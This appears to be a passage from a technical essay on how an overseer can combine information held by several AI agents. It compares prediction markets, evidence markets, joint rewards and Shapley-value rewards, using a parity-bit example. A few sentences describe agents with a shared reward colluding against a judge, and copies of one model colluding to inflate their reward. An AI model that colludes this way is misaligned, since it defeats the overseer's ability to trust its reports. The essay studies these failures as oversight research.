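Suppose the overseer opens a market on each bit instead of on whether the bits differ. A moves the price for its own bit to 0 or 1 and earns 0.25, B does the same, and the overseer works out the parity from the two prices. Neither agent has a reason to wait, because the other's trades don't change what it can earn on its own bit. If the overseer also offered a contract on the parity, both agents would again have a reason to wait, since the one that traded second could profit from two contracts instead of one.

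Thirty bits need 30 such contracts, which would cost the sponsor at most 7.5. Choosing the contracts is the hard part, because the overseer has to know in advance which facts matter, someone has to be able to verify each fact, and some agent has to be able to price it. If one of the 30 bits is itself the parity of two facts that different agents know, the market on that bit fails to combine what they know, and the overseer can't work out the answer.

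Chen and colleagues, who suggested the second contract in the Iowa example, studied which sets of contracts avoid this problem. They call a set informative if its prices always reach the values implied by the pooled information, and if the organiser can calculate the probability of the event she cares about from those prices. The second condition is needed because a contract that pays $1 whatever happens always has the right price but gives her no information about the event.

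A complete market, with one contract for each possible state, is informative whatever the traders know. In the two-bit problem, the contract for "A's bit is 0 and B's is 1" opens at 1/4. A moves the price to 1/2 if its bit is 0 and to 0 if its bit is 1, which reveals the bit. But 30 bits have 1,073,741,824 possible states, and the main obstacle is that traders would have to keep a price up to date for each one. The subsidy is a smaller obstacle, because under the logarithmic rule the sponsor's largest possible loss is only 30 times that on a single yes-or-no question.

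An overseer who cares about only one event may not do much better. If she doesn't know who knows what, Chen and colleagues prove that she needs at least

min(states where the event happens, states where it doesn't) − 1

contracts, none of which is a combination of the others. For the question "Are all 30 bits 1?" this bound is 0, and one contract is enough. For the parity of 30 bits it is 536,870,911.

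The proof constructs a two-bit problem in any market with too few contracts. In such a market, two different versions of "yes" have the same expected payoffs as each other, and so do two versions of "no". Each of two traders gets a signal that leaves one version of "yes" and one of "no" equally likely, and the answer is yes exactly when the signals match. Both traders then value every contract the same whichever signals they receive, so no price moves.

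If the organiser knows who knows what, a single contract can be enough. Chen and colleagues assign a different power of ten to every signal a trader might receive, and the contract pays the sum of the powers for the signals actually received. This payoff is separable because each trader's signal adds one number to it, and every combination of signals gives a different total.

For 30 bits, powers of two would also work, but the smallest bit would then account for only a billionth of the contract's range. If the payoff ran from 0 to 1, the agent holding that bit would expect to earn about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.25 from a contract of its own.

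Chen and colleagues also consider an organiser who must choose from a list of ordinary yes-or-no contracts. Finding the smallest informative set on the list is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It remains NP-hard even if the organiser knows exactly what the traders know, and even if there is only one trader, who knows everything. The organiser may still find a workable set that is larger than necessary.

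### Sharing evidence instead of estimates

The agents could also just state their bits. If everything they have read fits into one model's context window (the text it can consider at once) and nothing prevents them from sharing it, one model can read it all, and the overseer needs neither a market nor a debate. On HiddenBench, single models with all the facts did far better than groups that had to discuss them.

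On ordinary forecasting questions, however, several agents can do better than one. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 20 documents. In the main version, all three agents read the more relevant half of the documents, and each also got a share of the rest. They then exchanged arguments but not estimates, and any document one agent cited became available to the others. After a second round, the system averaged their forecasts.

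| What the agents read | What they exchange | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| partly different documents | arguments and cited documents | 0.165 |
| partly different documents | estimates only | 0.169 |
| partly different documents | nothing | 0.170 |
| the same documents | arguments and cited documents | 0.165 |
| the same documents | arguments, cited documents and estimates | 0.182 |

Five methods in which a single agent read everything scored between 0.194 and 0.252. Always forecasting the overall share of yes answers would have scored 0.178.

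Agents who had read the same documents did worse when they could see one another's estimates, probably because they copied each other. With estimates hidden, splitting the documents between agents made no difference here, though it helped on a second set of 231 questions (0.221 against 0.243). Exchanging only estimates was not significantly worse than exchanging evidence. But unlike fair parity bits, most of these documents are probably informative on their own, so an estimate can convey much of what an agent has learned.

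When there is too much for one model to read, *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) suggests a tree in which small groups report to local supervisors, which each pass a forecast and a summary up to the next level. For a parity question, a supervisor that knows the question can summarise any number of bits by their parity, but one that keeps only what changes its forecast will drop them all. If one agent has read the log, another has read the manual that explains it, and they report to different supervisors, each supervisor may leave out the fact the other needs.

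Privacy rules may also forbid an agent that has read medical records from passing them on. An overseer who learns only whether two bits differ can't tell what either bit is. But an agent that holds one of the bits can work out the other once it hears the answer, so it can be impossible to pool information and keep it private.

An agent may also have no document to show. A model that has learned regularities from its training data, as AlphaFold probably has, can give estimates but can't quote the evidence for them. The overseer can ask it narrower questions, but she then has to choose the right ones, just as she would have to choose the right contracts.

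### Paying for evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues mainly address the obstacle of self-interest. In their model, experts report in turn to a supervisor, and each earns a reward equal to the improvement their report makes in the supervisor's logarithmic score. If writing an explanation takes any effort, no expert writes one, because a trusted estimate changes the supervisor's forecast just as much on its own. The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any estimate that comes without an explanation.

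Honest estimates with honest explanations are then an equilibrium, provided that the sponsor multiplies the score by more than

(cost of writing the explanation) / (expected improvement in the score)

Explanations help later experts distinguish new evidence from evidence they already have, as when two people need to know whether they saw the same coin flip. The model assumes that pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed, which excludes the two-bit problem. In that problem, the first bit does not improve the score, so no multiplier is large enough.

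If each bit is 1 with probability 0.51, the first expert expects to improve the score by about 0.0002. To cover the cost of the explanation, the sponsor would have to multiply the score by about 5,000 times that cost. The expert would then win or lose about 100 times the cost on every question and only break even on average.

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay for evidence even when the forecast doesn't change. Their market uses a logarithmic scoring rule multiplied by a factor β, which falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who changes the forecast from p to q and submits evidence that lowers β from β₁ to β₂ receives

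β₂ log q − β₁ log p

where p and q are the probabilities given to what actually happened. Suppose A submits its bit, β falls from 1 to 0.9, and the forecast stays at 1/2. A earns 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, whatever the answer turns out to be. B can then work out the answer and earn about 0.62.

Agents who could choose when to trade would still prefer to go second. The overseer could remove this preference by lowering β to 0.5 after the first bit, so that each agent earned about 0.35. With ten bits, β would have to fall by 0.1 after each bit. But this works only if the measure of evidence quality gives a lone bit full credit before anyone can use that bit.

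Hossain and colleagues let the designer choose that measure, but say it should give no credit to evidence that is wrong, irrelevant or already known. A log entry may well look irrelevant to someone who hasn't read the manual, but a looser measure would also reward entries that really are irrelevant.

Traders can't be trusted to judge submitted evidence, because accepted evidence reduces what later traders can earn. Hossain and colleagues propose that a language model judge each submission and that anyone who thinks the model's judgment is mistaken can stake money on a challenge.

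### Sharing the reward

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts based on the supervisor's later forecasts, to discourage misleading explanations. This payment would also reward an expert for revealing the first of two bits, because the forecast improves once the second arrives. It is a joint reward, like paying two traders the sum of their profits or paying two debaters for the judge's accuracy.

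The usual objection to joint rewards is that agents will leave the work to others. Suppose each agent's reward is the full reduction in squared error, and finding a piece of evidence takes effort equivalent to 0.05 in the same units. In the earlier example of two tests that are each right 90% of the time, running the second test reduces the error by only another 0.035, so one agent will run its test and the other won't.

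With parity bits, by contrast, A's bit is worth 0.25 if A expects B to find its bit, and nothing if A expects B to do nothing. The agents therefore have little opportunity to free-ride, but they may all stay idle because each expects the others to. With ten agents, each would have reason to look for its bit only if it thought every one of the others was at least 84% likely to find theirs.

Joint rewards also multiply the amount the sponsor pays. Paying ten agents 0.25 each costs 2.5, while dividing a single 0.25 among them gives each agent 0.025, less than the evidence costs. During training a reward is only a number, so the total payment doesn't matter, but the agents may have trouble learning from a joint reward. If each agent at first reveals its bit half the time, the other nine agents all reveal theirs in only one episode out of 512 on average. In the remaining episodes, an agent's own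 choice makes no difference to its reward.

Agents with a common reward may also collude if the reward depends on a judge's confidence instead of an actual outcome, as it does for the two debaters. Even honest cooperation can make a market harder to read, because a coded price would mislead anyone who took it for a probability.

### Judging information in context

Another approach is to reward each piece of information separately, but only after the judge has seen the rest. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) describes the general problem as rewarding evidence for what it adds, after allowing for its cost, duplication and strategic withholding.

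*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) starts from the problem that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect the information and decide whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf.

That model may still lack context. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. A seller's claim raises this to 0.4, but further context would lower it to 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, the claim alone seems to the buyer to be worth (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, while the claim and the context together seem to be worth (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. A seller who is paid the apparent value will therefore withhold the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the logarithmic rule, which leads to the same conclusion,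 but the quadratic rule gives simpler numbers.

In a recursive information market, the inspecting model can go back to the market for information about the information on offer, then for information about that, and so on to a fixed depth. It keeps everything it buys for later decisions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why keeping it matters with a buyer choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, it would choose rice. It needs both facts when choosing the meal to see that boiled legumes are better.

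They prove that, before the buyer knows what sellers will offer, this procedure has at least as high an expected value as any other that uses only purchased information. They also built a working server for such a market but report no experiments on its performance.

One proposal for training AI systems is a marginal-value reward. Copies of a model supply information in turn, and the evaluator records what she would decide after each piece. At the end, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each piece improved her decision. In the example, the best estimate is 0.2, and each reward is the reduction in squared error. The claim moved her from 0.1 to 0.4, so it earns 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The context moved her from 0.4 to 0.2, so it earns 0.04.

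This fixes the problem of missing context, but not the two-bit problem. The first bit doesn't change the evaluator's forecast, so it earns nothing even when she looks back knowing both bits. The second earns the whole 0.25. Two agents who each hold one bit would still each wait for the other to go first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that every copy has the same information, so in their setting one copy could supply both bits and earn the 0.25.

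An evaluator could credit the first bit by asking at the end how much worse her forecast would have been without each piece of information. Or she could calculate the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory that averages what each piece adds across every possible order of arrival. The table compares the rewards for two parity bits with those for two copies of a log that settles the question. These figures follow from the definitions and aren't from the paper.

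| Reward for each piece | First parity bit | Second parity bit | First copy of the log | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the decision improved when it arrived | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| How much worse the decision would be without it | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Only the Shapley value rewards both kinds of evidence whatever the order, without paying out more than the evidence is worth. But it requires the evaluator to say what she would have believed without evidence she has already read, which is hard for a person but easy for a fresh copy of a language model. Thirty pieces of evidence also have about a billion subsets, so she would have to sample them. An agent could also raise its share by submitting the same log twice under different names. If another agent had submitted that log once, the share would rise from 1/8 to 1/6.

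Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that a fixed group of agents could collude to maximise its total reward under their scheme, so the procedure has to let another agent join and expose the collusion. This may not help much if the newcomer is a copy of the same model and is also willing to collude.

The other weakness is that a cheap objection can keep out good information. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, the evaluator starts out favouring option 0, but option 1 is better. One fact shows this, a second fact, which is cheap, seems to refute it, and a third would answer the refutation but costs 100. Nobody offers the first fact, because someone else could profit by refuting it and a defence would cost too much. They hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer.

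### When the overseer doesn't know who knows what

Most of these remedies work best when the overseer knows how the agents' information fits together. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) considers experts whose information may overlap in unknown ways. It argues that theory and experiments virtually guarantee an efficient prediction market only in trivial cases, such as when all relevant information is common knowledge. It therefore modifies the market so that traders have only public information to process.

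Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that an organiser can choose from only three kinds of contract that work for any division of information: Arrow–Debreu securities, contracts that pay the same in every state, and contracts that pay their highest amount in one state, their lowest in another and a middle amount in all the others.

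The earlier contract, which pays $2 if the first bit is 1 plus $1 if the second bit is 1, works when each trader knows one of the bits. It can fail when one trader knows the second bit and the other knows only whether the bits match. For example, if both bits are fair and they differ three times out of four, both traders value the contract at $1.50 whatever they observe, so the price never moves.

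Galanis and Mikhalishchev let traders buy more evidence before each trade. Suppose both bits are 0, and the trader who knows the second bit buys a clue that always appears when both are 0 and half the time otherwise. The clue appears, and the trader lowers the price to $1.20. The other trader knows that the bits match and can work out that the price would have stayed at $1.50 if both were 1, so this trader lowers the price to its correct value of $0 and profits without having paid for the clue.

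If a contract pays a different amount in every state and evidence is cheap enough, the contract's price provably converges to the right value in every equilibrium, whatever each trader knows at the start. In a numerical example, traders buy no evidence until its cost falls below a threshold. One trader then starts to buy, and the market immediately becomes completely accurate. The average of the traders' separate forecasts improves only gradually as the cost falls further.

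The guarantee doesn't cover the two-bit question itself. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that contracts with its pattern of payoffs can fail whenever evidence has a cost, however small. Any yes-or-no question with at least two states for each answer has this pattern. An overseer who wants the guarantee would have to trade a contract that pays a different amount in every state, and work out the yes-or-no answer from its price.

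If a yes-or-no market stays stuck even though agents can buy evidence cheaply, its price can't be far wrong on average. Suppose the market is on whether two bits differ. They differ 99% of the time, and seeing either bit alone doesn't change that probability, so the price stays at 0.99. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that found out the answer would expect to gain 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so it won't investigate if that costs 0.02. In general, a price v can stay stuck only if v(1 − v), its expected squared error, is no more than the cost of finding out the answer.

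That may not reassure an overseer who has asked whether a system is safe. A market stuck at 0.99 leaves a 1% chance that it isn't, even though the agents already have the information to tell her whether it is safe.
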